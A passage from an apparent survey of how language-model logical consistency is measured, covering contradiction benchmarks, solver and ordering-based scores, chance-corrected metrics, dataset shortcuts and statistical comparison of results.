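| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% / 56% | 84% / 60% | 86% / 63% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79% / 55% | 82% / 59% | 84% / 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% / 52% | 82% / 56% | 84% / 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% / 50% | 80% / 54% | 82% / 57% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 74% / 46% | 78% / 50% | 80% / 53% |

Even with voting, at least 37% of each model's bundles contained a contradiction. The contradictions also came early. When DeepSeek-R1 answered directly, its prefix consistency was 70%. If that figure and its 56% set consistency rate come from the same answers, its inconsistent bundles stayed satisfiable for about a third of their length, or roughly two answers.

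These numbers are hard to reconcile with the public version of the data, though. According to its description, *Cross-Query Contradiction Benchmark* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026), 55% of the gold labels are "unknown", but the models in the paper answered "unknown" only 17% to 19% of the time. On the public data, at least 36% of their answers would be wrong, so their accuracy could be at most 64%, well below every figure in the table. The public files are labeled "v2", so the paper may have used an earlier version with a different mix of labels. Until someone reruns the models on the public data, it's safer to treat the table as a rough indication.

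### What if a model always answers "unknown"?

Such a model can never fail the satisfiability test. On the public data it would be only 55% accurate but have perfect scores on all four measures: 100% set consistency, 100% prefix consistency, no contradictions and no revisions.

Salla and colleagues checked that their repair step hadn't just relied on this loophole. Adding the step changed the share of "unknown" answers by less than one percentage point. They also report an F1 score for the "unknown" label, which falls when a model uses the label too often. These checks are sensible, but the metric still has the loophole, so anyone who uses the set consistency rate should also report how often the model answered "unknown".

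A subtler problem is that "unknown" is also a claim, namely that the premises don't settle the matter. Suppose the model in the invented case had answered "unknown" about Cal. The formula would then be satisfiable, with Cal holding the key. But according to the model's first two answers, the premises rule out Ann and Bob, which would prove that Cal has it. So "unknown" contradicts the other answers, but the solver doesn't detect this because "unknown" adds no commitment to check. A stricter test would check whether the premises and the other commitments entail a statement that the model called unknown. Salla and colleagues allow such answers to be recorded as "undetermined", but only for analysis.

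### The solver depends on the translation

A solver's verdict is reliable only if the formulas it receives match what the model meant. One case in the public data has five people at a round table and includes the question "Can Charlie sit at position 3?" The gold label is "unknown", because Charlie sits there in some valid arrangements but not in others. In ordinary English the answer is "yes", because one such arrangement is enough. Suppose a model answers "yes" to this question and to the same question about Eve, and the translator turns these answers into "Charlie sits at position 3" and "Eve sits at position 3". The solver will report a contradiction, although the model only said that each of them could sit there.

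In a manual check of 100 cases, Salla and colleagues found that 91% to 95% of the translations were accurate, depending on the domain. If about 93% of answers are translated correctly and errors are independent, roughly a third of six-question bundles contain at least one mistranslation.

The system falls back to "unknown" when a translation fails or the solver takes more than 30 seconds. This removes a commitment, which can hide a contradiction but never create one. Salla and colleagues call the fallback conservative, but it isn't conservative for measuring consistency, because it can only make the answers look more consistent.

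Researchers could avoid translation by asking a language model to judge the whole set, but its reliability varies a lot. In experiments by He and colleagues, models were given sets of about 30 claims that included some contradictions and asked for the largest consistent subset. Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept on one dataset, but 98% on another. When a program used the same model to test smaller groups and locate each conflict, it kept 97% on the first dataset and 96% on the second. In a 2025 test by Lin and colleagues that used 380 problems with contradictory map directions, OpenAI's o4-mini detected the contradiction in 99% of the problems and GPT-4o in only 15%.

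### Drawing answers as arrows

Checking consistency doesn't require a solver when all the questions are about order. Lin and colleagues ask a model which of two things came first, or which of two places is further east, for every pair in a set. They draw each answer as an arrow from the item earlier in the order to the later one. The answers are consistent if the items can be arranged in a line with every arrow pointing forward, which is impossible if any of the arrows form a loop.

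Suppose a model says that A came before B, B came before C, and C came before A. If we draw each answer as an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, the arrows form a loop. Reversing the last arrow leaves the order A, B, C, so one of the three arrows (33%) has to change.

The published score for this loop would be higher, because Lin and colleagues ask about each pair twice, once as "A and B" and once as "B and A". With N items, their formula is:

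inconsistency = R / (N × (N − 1) / 2)

R is the number of arrows that must be reversed, and the score is R divided by half the total number of arrows. No set of answers needs more reversals than that, because if more than half the arrows point backward in some line, fewer than half do when the line is flipped. If the model gives the same verdict both times it is asked about each pair, the loop has six arrows, two of which must be reversed, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. A model that always answers "before" reaches the maximum of 100%, since it puts A before B and then B before A.

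The score is twice the share of answers that need to change. For example, GPT-4o scored 4.21% on a set of 20 artworks, so 8 of its 380 answers needed to change.

Finding the smallest possible R is impractical for large sets. Lin and colleagues instead ranked the items by how many arrows point at them and counted the arrows that run against the ranking, so their scores may be somewhat too high. As a check, they used a second method that places the items on a number line and shifts them to fit the answers as well as possible. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

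A completely reversed timeline gets a perfect score. If the true order is A, B, C and the model consistently says C, B, A, the arrows form no loop, so none needs to be reversed. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, researchers can also fix the true order in advance. The score is then the error rate, which is the number of arrows that disagree with the true order divided by all N × (N − 1) arrows. By this measure, the reversed timeline has an error rate of 100%.

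It also helps to know what random answers would score. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares each model's result with those from 50 graphs that have the same connections but randomly chosen arrow directions.

Another method counts loops of three, called circular triads. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classic score that equals 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. The two methods can weigh the same mistake very differently. Suppose 20 items, with one arrow per pair, are in perfect order except that the last item beats the first. Reversing that one arrow, 0.5% of the 190, fixes the order. But the same arrow creates 18 circular triads out of a possible 330, which lowers the triad score by 5.5 percentage points.

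Neither method measures whether a model would give the same ranking again. A program that picked a new random order every time would have no loops within a run, but its rankings would be useless. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measure stability between runs separately. They had three models rank people for homelessness services and emergency care. The Llama model had the fewest circular triads, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most stable.

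### Results for dates and places

Lin and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on sets of 20 to 51 real items. Because of the models' age, the scores below are weak evidence about current models. Lower scores are better. For places, the first number is for east–west comparisons and the second is for north–south.

| Model | Artworks | Ancient figures | Recent figures | US cities | US states |
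|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% / 1.1% | 0.4% / 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.9% / 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% / 1.1% | 0.7% / 1.8% |
| o1-mini | 21.9% | 36.8% | 14.5% | 4.7% / 3.7% | 2.3% / 2.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% / 25.5% | 88.2% / 24.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2% | 56.1% | 50.1% | 83.9% / 17.9% | 73.8% / 20.7% |
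| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% / 75.1% | 79.5% / 79.0% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B did much worse on east–west comparisons than on north–south ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to negative numbers. US longitudes are negative when measured as degrees east, so a model has to treat −82 as further east than −91.

But that can't be the whole explanation. A model that made this mistake every time would produce a mirror image of the map, which is perfectly consistent and would score 0%. Scores above 80% mean that the models got the comparison wrong only some of the time, or that their answers depended on which place came first. Lin and colleagues found responses where a model analyzed two items in the opposite order from the question and then didn't switch its answer back. They also found that some models tended to give one answer, such as "before", whatever the question.

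Qwen3-235B did worse than the far smaller Llama-3-8B on most of these sets, but on a family-tree task it made fewer errors than GPT-4o (8.8% against 13.7%). Its map scores may be due to a problem with the test setup rather than with its reasoning.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the coordinates of US states, which raised its accuracy on those coordinates from about 27% to 96%. But its inconsistency score when comparing states stayed at about 33%.

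Another test used invented places, so that models couldn't rely on memory. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini all scored 0% when the prompt gave every place's coordinates. When the prompt gave only each place's position relative to the previous one, GPT-4o scored about 72%, DeepSeek-R1 about 26%, and o4-mini 0% east–west and 3% north–south. Some of these figures may be loop scores rather than error rates. In principle they should be error rates, since the prompt fixes the true order, but several other models scored around 80%, and guessing between two directions would give an error rate of only 50%.

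### Many questions under one set of rules

Timelines have only one kind of relation, but *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, January 2026) links questions through an ontology, which is a fixed list of properties and rules connecting them. The benchmark has 621 yes-or-no questions about 30 mathematical systems that change over time, such as models of weather or of neurons. The questions are based on 11 properties, such as "chaotic", "random" and "periodic".

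One rule is that a chaotic system is never random. Its equations determine its behavior completely, even if that behavior looks random. So a language model that calls the Lorenz system (a simple set of equations for convection) both chaotic and random has given inconsistent answers under this rule. Most of the rules hold in only one direction. For example, every chaotic system is sensitive to small changes in its starting point, but not every system with that sensitivity is chaotic.

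In the January benchmark, a model that answers "no" to all 11 properties breaks no rules, because every rule applies only when a system has some property. This is a version of the always-unknown problem.

Thomas defines counts of contradictions and broken rules, but the results tables include only accuracy and "dialogue accuracy", which is the share of conversations of three to six questions in which every answer is correct.

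| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct | 94.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 88.2% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 91.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 91.6% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Direct | 91.6% | 75.5% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | Chain of thought | 89.5% | 65.3% |

The dialogue percentages all fit a total of 49 conversations. If so, LLaMA-3's lead over GPT-4 with direct prompts is only three conversations. Every model also scored 0% on questions that combine several kinds of reasoning. Guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, so these zeros suggest a very small set of questions or a scoring error.

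*ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026), the much larger second version published in May, has 40,886 questions about 165 systems, with 27 properties and 78 links between them. Thomas also measured how far some models' answers were from satisfying these links, which Thomas had not done for the first version. A solver found the smallest number of answers that had to change for each system's answers to satisfy all 78 links, a measure much like the revision cost in the case-file benchmark. The solver changed 11.2% of LLaMA 3.1-8B's answers and 19.0% of Mistral-7B's.

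The two models were about equally accurate, at 60.2% and 61.3%. But LLaMA answered "true" only 21.6% of the time, compared with 56.2% for Mistral. LLaMA may have needed fewer changes partly because a model that rarely attributes a property to a system triggers fewer rules.

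## How much of a consistency score comes from accuracy or chance?

The all-correct rate is the share of bundles with every answer right. It depends on how many answers are wrong and on whether the wrong answers fall in the same bundles or in different ones. Accuracy already measures how many are wrong, so the all-correct rate adds information only about how the errors are spread.

### How accuracy limits the all-correct rate

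Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of questions and gets 150 of the 200 answers right. If the 50 wrong answers are all in different pairs, 50 pairs are fully correct. If they come two to a pair, 75 pairs are fully correct. So the share of fully correct pairs could be anywhere from 50% to 75% with the same 75% accuracy.

Johnson and Marasović give the general rule. With n pairs and a correct answers, the number of fully correct pairs, c, must satisfy

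max(0, a − n) ≤ c ≤ ⌊a/2⌋

where ⌊a/2⌋ is a/2 rounded down. The upper limit holds because each fully correct pair uses up two correct answers. For the lower limit, there are 2n − a wrong answers and each can spoil at most one pair, so at least n − (2n − a) = a − n pairs survive.

If the 50 wrong answers fell at random, about 56 of the 100 pairs would be fully correct on average, because the chance that both answers in a pair are right is 150/200 × 149/199, or 56.2% (almost the same as 0.75 squared). The standard deviation of this count is about two pairs, so a five-point difference in the all-correct rate between two equally accurate models is large.

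### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović turn this comparison into a score called relative consistency. It is the probability that a model with the same number of correct answers, scattered at random, would have no more fully correct pairs than the real model. The probability of exactly c fully correct pairs is

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

and relative consistency adds up these probabilities for every possible number of pairs, k, up to the model's own:

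RC(c, a) = Σ P(k | a), for all possible k ≤ c

C(n, c) counts the ways to choose c things from n. The numerator counts the ways to choose which pairs are fully correct, which of the remaining pairs have one right answer, and which answer in each of those pairs is right. The denominator counts all the ways to place *a* correct answers among 2n questions.

If a model answers four of the six questions in three pairs correctly, there are 15 possible arrangements of its correct answers. Twelve have one fully correct pair and three have two. A model with two fully correct pairs has a relative consistency of 100%. A model with one scores 80%, even though that is the worst possible result, because the formula counts ties in the model's favor. Ties matter much less in large datasets.

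A more accurate model can have a lower relative consistency. Johnson and Marasović compare two hypothetical models on 100 pairs:

| Correct answers | Fully correct pairs | Average if errors fall at random | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of 200 | 45 | 42.1 | 93.0% |
| 150 of 200 | 55 | 56.2 | 37.1% |

The second model is more useful because it gets more questions and more pairs right. But it gets slightly fewer pairs right than it would if its errors were scattered at random, while the first model gets more than random scattering would give it.

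In real results from 2020, two systems had nearly identical all-correct rates but very different relative consistency. A program that analyzes the grammar of sentences got both answers right in 17.3% of 150 pairs, and a reading-comprehension model did so in 17.6% of 974 pairs. The grammar program's accuracy was 55.3%, so with random errors it would have gotten both answers right in about 31% of pairs, and its relative consistency was close to zero. The reading model's accuracy was 40.1%, so the same calculation gives 16%, and its relative consistency was 97.8%.

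The reading model beat its baseline by only about 1.5 percentage points. Relative consistency works like a significance test, so with many pairs even a small excess gives a score near 100%. It can't tell small effects from large ones once it reaches that ceiling. For example, Johnson and Marasović report 100.0% for the same language model after each of three kinds of training. A simple measure of size is the share of the available room that a model uses:

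(observed rate − rate expected by chance) / (highest possible rate − rate expected by chance)

By this measure the three versions score about 40%, 41% and 34%, and the last of these is the most accurate of the three. None is near its limit, although Johnson and Marasović describe a relative consistency of 100% as a peak. (In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024), "relative consistency score" is the name of a different measure, which concerns whether models that solve hard problems also solve easier ones.)

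### When some questions are harder than others

The formula for relative consistency treats all arrangements of errors as equally likely, and so in effect assumes that every question is equally hard. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The assumption can make relative consistency come out too high or too low.

Suppose a model always gets both answers right in 50 easy pairs and has a 50% chance on each question in 50 hard pairs. Its accuracy is about 75%, but we should expect 62 or 63 fully correct pairs instead of 56, which gives a relative consistency above 99%. Suppose another model always answers the original question correctly but gets only half of the rewrites right. Its accuracy is also 75%, but it has only 50 fully correct pairs, the minimum at that accuracy, and its relative consistency is close to zero. In both models, the answer to one question doesn't affect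 the answer to the other.

In most consistency benchmarks, the model answers each question in a separate conversation and can't see its earlier answers. Its errors on related questions are therefore correlated only when the questions are hard for it for the same reason. The model may lack a fact it needs for both answers, which is what researchers usually want to detect. The cause could also be a confusing passage or a wrong gold label, which affects every model.

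Comparing models on the same questions helps tell these apart. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam questions with various rewordings. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the questions, or in something the two models have in common.

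Researchers can correct for differences in difficulty between question types by using a separate accuracy for each type. The model that gets all the originals and half the rewrites right then has an expected all-correct rate of 100% × 50% = 50%, which matches its actual score.

### Larger bundles and ConsistencyBench

Accuracy affects the score more when bundles are larger. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k questions in a bundle right with probability p^k. For five questions at 90% accuracy, that probability is 59%, close to the 60.3% that Gu and Chen found for GPT-5.4-mini.

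ConsistencyBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 1,904 questions in 493 logically related sets, covering six categories of formal and commonsense reasoning. According to *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, the best of 18 models, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but reached only 46.7% "set-level consistency". The gap between the two figures was 36 to 57 percentage points across the models.

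The average set has 1,904 / 493 = 3.86 questions. If a set passes only when every answer is correct, independent errors predict a rate of about

0.83^3.86 = 49%

With 493 sets, the margin of error on 46.7% is about 4.4 points, so GPT-4.1's result would be indistinguishable from what independent errors would produce. About 324 wrong answers would be spread over 263 failed sets, and at least three-quarters of those sets would contain only one.

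The abstract doesn't define set-level consistency, so this conclusion depends on how the paper defines it. If a set passes whenever its answers don't conflict, a set of wrong but compatible answers would pass too, and 49% would be the wrong baseline. The baseline also depends on how much set sizes vary. Removing questions from a set raises its chance of passing by more than adding the same number lowers it, so a mix of sizes raises the expected rate. If every set had either two or six questions and the average stayed the same, independent errors would predict 52%. GPT-4.1 would then score somewhat below the baseline, which would mean its errors were spread across more sets than chance predicts.

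The largest gaps do need another explanation. With 3.86 questions per set and equally hard questions, independent errors can produce a gap of at most 46 points, at an accuracy of about 62%. If the all-correct definition applies, a model with a 57-point gap must have spread its errors over more sets than independent errors would. This could happen if most sets contain one question of a type the model finds hard, such as a contrapositive. Gap size is also a poor way to rank models, because a model that gets every question wrong has no gap.

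### Do errors compound?

The independent-error baseline also helps to check claims that errors compound. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the official rules for judging how far flaws in a clinical trial might have distorted its results. For each result, the model answers 22 detailed questions, rates the risk in five areas, and gives an overall rating. The rules set out how the area ratings should follow from the answers, and how the overall rating should follow from the area ratings.

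Ten of the 22 questions apply only if earlier answers make them relevant. The first check is whether the model marks these "not applicable" exactly when it should, given its own earlier answers. Raising each model's success rate to the tenth power predicts how often it should get all ten right:

| Model | One question | All ten, predicted | All ten, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.88% | 89.35% | 88.99% |
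| Qwen3 32B | 80.83% | 11.90% | 8.80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.18% | 2.17% | 0.00% |

Huang and colleagues report a "catastrophic" compounding of errors, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 98.88% on single questions but 45.13% when the whole chain of judgments must follow the rules. However, its errors compounded no more than independent errors would. Gemini's ratings for the five areas matched the rules 95.1%, 58.5%, 87.9%, 97.5% and 99.1% of the time. If the errors were independent, all five would match 47.2% of the time, and the observed rate was 46.75%. Including the other two levels lowers the prediction to about 42%, slightly below the actual 45.13%. The main problem is the area at 58.5%, since the whole chain can't succeed more often than its weakest part.

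### Some rules are easy to satisfy by chance

Violation rates don't depend on gold labels, but they have a chance level too. For example, the rule "if X and Y are true, then Z is true" involves three statements, which have eight combinations of truth values. Only the combination with X and Y true and Z false breaks the rule, so random answers satisfy it in 7 of 8 cases. A negation rule, which requires exactly one of a statement and its negation to be true, holds in only 2 of 4 combinations.

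*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* expresses this as a rule's informativeness, measured in bits:

I = −log₂(share of combinations that satisfy the rule)

The paper also corrects a model's score for chance by calculating how far it has moved from the chance level towards 100%:

ρ = (satisfaction rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

The last column shows what this does to a model that satisfies each rule 90% of the time.

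| Rule | Satisfied by chance | Informativeness | Corrected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity ("if X and Y, then Z") | 87.5% | 0.193 | 20% |
| Implication ("if X, then Y") | 75% | 0.415 | 60% |
| Negation (exactly one is true) | 50% | 1 | 80% |

A 10% violation rate is therefore an unimpressive result for transitivity and a good one for negation. But other tests called "transitivity" are much harder to pass by chance. If a program picks a random winner for every pair among five items, its choices contain no cycle only 12% of the time (120 of 1,024 outcomes). So Mistral 7B's 95.1% on groups of five summaries, mentioned earlier, was far above chance, while its 51.2% on negated questions was not.

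These chance levels assume that a model answers "true" half the time. A program that answers "true" at random 20% of the time satisfies the transitivity rule in 96.8% of cases but the negation rule in only 32%. A better baseline uses the model's own frequency of "true" answers. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, address the extreme case of a model that passes a negation check by accepting neither a statement nor its negation. They add the model's support for the two, p(φ) + p(¬φ), and a low total shows that the model is abstaining.

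Repeating a question also changes the chance level. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that random guessing among five options has about a one-in-ten-million chance (0.2 to the tenth power) of getting ten correct answers in ten tries. But that holds only if the guesses are independent. A model that always guesses option B will be right all ten times on every question where B is correct, which is 20% of questions if the correct positions are evenly spread.

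### What ProbCT found

The same paper introduces ProbCT, a set of tests for models trained to predict text but not to answer questions. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues turned facts from two databases into incomplete sentences such as "A Golden Retriever is a...". They then used GPT-5o-mini to remove examples that were unnatural, ambiguous, obscure or false. This left between 915 and 1,468 examples for each of five tests, and fewer for models that split the relevant words into several pieces.

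The researchers measure the probability the model gives to a particular next word, such as "dog" or "mammal", rather than asking it whether a statement is true. These probabilities are often tiny because many continuations are possible, so they scale them up according to how many plausible alternatives the model seems to have. They then calculate the probability that the rule holds and count the examples where this is higher than chance. The table shows the smallest and largest models in each family.

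| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

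The last two columns test whether a model avoids assigning one thing to two incompatible categories or locations. Chance affects even these scores. If the probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, about 50% of the negation examples and 66% of the transitivity examples would beat the chance level.

One of the paper's examples suggests a harmless cause for the fall in transitivity and implication scores as models grow. To complete "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of...", the smallest Gemma model gives "flea" a scaled probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78. The 12B model gives "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. Under the rule, "insect" must be acceptable if "flea" is, so the larger model fails badly. But "flea" is the more informative answer, and nothing suggests that the larger model would label "fleas are insects" as false. The smaller model passes largely because it gives "flea" such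 a low probability. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

Requiring the true statements themselves to hold, instead of only the rule connecting them, eliminated the decline for Gemma and Qwen, but not for Llama. Switching from the standard scaling method to an alternative raised Gemma-3-12B's score on exclusive places from 23.8% to 59.4%, but negation scores stayed low under every method.

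### Comparing two scores fairly

Two all-correct rates are comparable only if the bundles have the same sizes and the researchers report accuracy for each question type. Readers can then compare each model's rate with the product of its accuracies. For violation rates, the equivalent is to shuffle a model's answers between bundles, keeping each answer with its question type, and then count the violations.

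Models also contradict themselves through random variation, so researchers need a baseline in which the test conditions stay the same. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* compares related answers given under different configurations with answers given under the same one. Contradictions were roughly twice as common when the configuration changed. Without the baseline, all the contradictions between configurations would have looked like effects of the change.

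Such a baseline is especially important when a test combines many judgments. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judge models whether a conversation broke any rule in a set, and then asked about each rule separately. The two verdicts disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with 57 rules. Some growth is inevitable because false alarms accumulate, as in pairwise checking. A 1% false alarm rate per rule gives a 44% chance of at least one false alarm among 57 rules. But random mistakes can't explain all of the disagreement, because the judges were significantly more lenient on most rules when they saw the full set, and stricter on very few.

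Confidence intervals should treat the bundle, not the question, as the unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for questions that belong together:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/N²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same set. For GPT-4.1's 83.0% accuracy on ConsistencyBench, the margin of error is about 1.7 points if the answers within a set are unrelated, and about 3.3 points if they are always all right or all wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a significance test on 23,170 observations, but these come from only 800 original questions, so the test understates the uncertainty.

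When two models answer the same bundles, researchers should calculate the uncertainty of the difference by comparing the models' results on each bundle. Suppose one model passes 60 of 100 bundles and the other passes 50. Treating the results as separate samples gives a difference of 10 points with a margin of error of about 14. But if the first model passes 12 bundles that the second fails, and the second passes only 2 that the first fails, the paired comparison gives a margin of about 7, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this paired approach to more than two models.

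These formulas rely on a normal approximation, which *Position* (2025) advises against for datasets with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model passes all 50 bundles, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every pass rate as equally likely gives a 95% interval from about 93% to almost 100%.

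## Which dataset artefacts can make a model look consistent?

A model can answer every question in a bundle correctly without doing the intended reasoning if the questions all contain the same dataset artefact, a pattern that helps predict the label only because of how the dataset was built. A rule that exploits such a pattern is called a shortcut.

Shortcuts can make a model look more consistent or less, depending on where the giveaway is. Suppose the premises are "All cats are mammals" and "Tom is a cat", and a model answers "yes" whenever all the nouns in the question also appear in the premises:

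| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Tom a mammal? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it true that Tom is a mammal? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Tom belong to the class Mammalia? | No | Yes |
| Is it false that Tom is a mammal? | Yes | No |

The first two answers agree because the rewording kept the same nouns. The third question replaces "mammal", so the model contradicts itself even though it followed the same rule. The fourth question keeps the nouns but reverses the correct answer, and the model accepts both a statement and its negation.

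### Always giving the same answer

The crudest shortcut is to ignore the question. As mentioned earlier, a program that always outputs "yes" passes five of the six standard checks. It can also look exceptionally consistent when compared with random errors. If a benchmark groups its questions into bundles of five, and the correct answers are all "yes" in half the bundles and all "no" in the other half, the program gets all five answers right in 50% of the bundles. Independent guesses would do that only 3% of the time. If one question in each bundle is replaced with its negation, the program no longer gets any bundle entirely right, although its accuracy stays the same.

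Trained models can come close to this. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) introduces ParaNLU, a dataset of 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. In most of the problems, a model decides whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a woman throws a bowling ball and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike, a new sentence saying that the ball falls in the gutter first makes the conclusion less likely. The paraphrases reword the new sentence without changing the correct answer.

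Their consistency score, like Jiang and Zhai's agreement score, counts two versions of a problem as consistent if the model gets both right or both wrong:

P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

Here θ is the model's accuracy on the paraphrases of one problem, and E is the average over all problems. On one set of problems, a small version of GPT-3 was 88.0% consistent but only 51.3% accurate, where guessing would be 50% accurate. RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained on the task, was 84.6% accurate but barely more consistent, at 90.1%.

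Srikanth and colleagues also correct for accuracy by calculating the share of the variation in a model's correctness that comes from wording, which is (1 − P_C) / (2a(1 − a)) for a model with accuracy a. This share is about 24% for GPT-3 and 38% for RoBERTa, so GPT-3 seems less sensitive to wording even though it was nearly guessing. The researchers saw the same pattern during training, where RoBERTa models trained on 5% or less of the examples gave one answer to everything and were highly consistent, then became less consistent as they learned the task.

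### A shortcut that beats most models

JustLogic, the source of the earlier example about relics and fertilizers, contains a subtler artefact. Chen and colleagues fill each argument with sentences picked at random from a database of about a million. In true and false items, the statement to evaluate is the argument's conclusion or its negation, but in "uncertain" items it is a sentence on the same topic that their program picks from outside the argument.

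An "uncertain" statement therefore rarely repeats the premises. The longest run of words it shares with them averages 2.5 words, compared with more than 10 for true and false statements. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues test a rule that exploits this:

1. If the content of the statement doesn't appear in the premises, answer "uncertain".
2. Otherwise, answer "false" if the statement contains a negating phrase and "true" if it doesn't.

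The rule does no reasoning, but it answers 71.8% of the test items correctly from the text alone. With the generator's record of which sentences it used where, the rule reaches 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten tested models. The second step probably works because the generator negates only about 30% of conclusions, so most true statements are affirmative.

The statement's wording is a second clue. The generator nearly always wraps true and false statements in a phrase such as "The claim that... holds true", but it does this for only 37.9% of uncertain ones. A simple classifier trained only on the statement's words, without the premises, scored 63.2%, compared with 35.0% for always choosing the most common label. Picking the uncertain statements from the premises would remove the first clue but not the second.

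To see how much the artefacts inflate the models' scores, Chen and colleagues rescored the models on items where the rule can't help:

| | All items | True and false items only | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
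| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 29.0% | 43.5% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5 lost only 5.6 points on the items where the shortcut rule gives the wrong answer, while Llama-3-70B lost 15.5. People did better on those items than overall, which suggests they weren't using the shortcut, but the study had only 18 participants, who answered seven questions each.

The drop doesn't prove that the weaker models were matching words. A model that tries to find a proof, fails and answers "uncertain" would show much the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" on 67.7% of the items, although that was correct for only 34.9%. The items on which the rule fails may also be harder for other reasons, since many probably involve negated conclusions.

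All of these results are accuracies. JustLogic has no bundles, so it doesn't measure consistency, but we can easily work out what answers the rule would give on one. Suppose the premises are "If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus" and "Fertilizers do not contain phosphorus". They entail that relics are not artifacts.

| Statement | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
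| Relics are artifacts | True | False |
| The claim that relics are artifacts holds true | True | False |
| It is not true that relics are artifacts | False | True |
| Relics attract tourists | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Three of the four answers are wrong, yet they pass both the paraphrase check and the negation check. The negated statement would have exposed a program that always answers "true", but it doesn't expose this rule, which reverses its answer when the statement contains a negation. The solver test of Salla and colleagues would catch the error because it checks the answers against the premises as well as against each other. In the original relics problem, however, the premises entail the affirmative statement "fertilizers contain phosphorus", so the rule would get every answer in the corresponding bundle right and the solver would find no contradiction.

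### How to make evidence insufficient

Fact-checking datasets have a label much like "uncertain", called "not enough information", for claims that the supplied evidence neither supports nor refutes. Dataset builders have to find or invent this insufficient evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested how much that choice matters by training models on scientific claims and changing only the evidence attached to the "not enough information" items.

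Three small language models were trained on items where a fixed placeholder stood in for the missing evidence. In all 15 training runs, the models identified the "insufficient evidence" label perfectly on new placeholder items (F1 score of 1) but never chose it on items with relevant but insufficient evidence (F1 score of 0).

Qiu and colleagues also had two annotators check a set of difficult items and used 54 of them as a test. The table shows how often the model DeBERTa correctly classified the evidence as insufficient.

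| Evidence in the training items | Recognized as insufficient |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0% |
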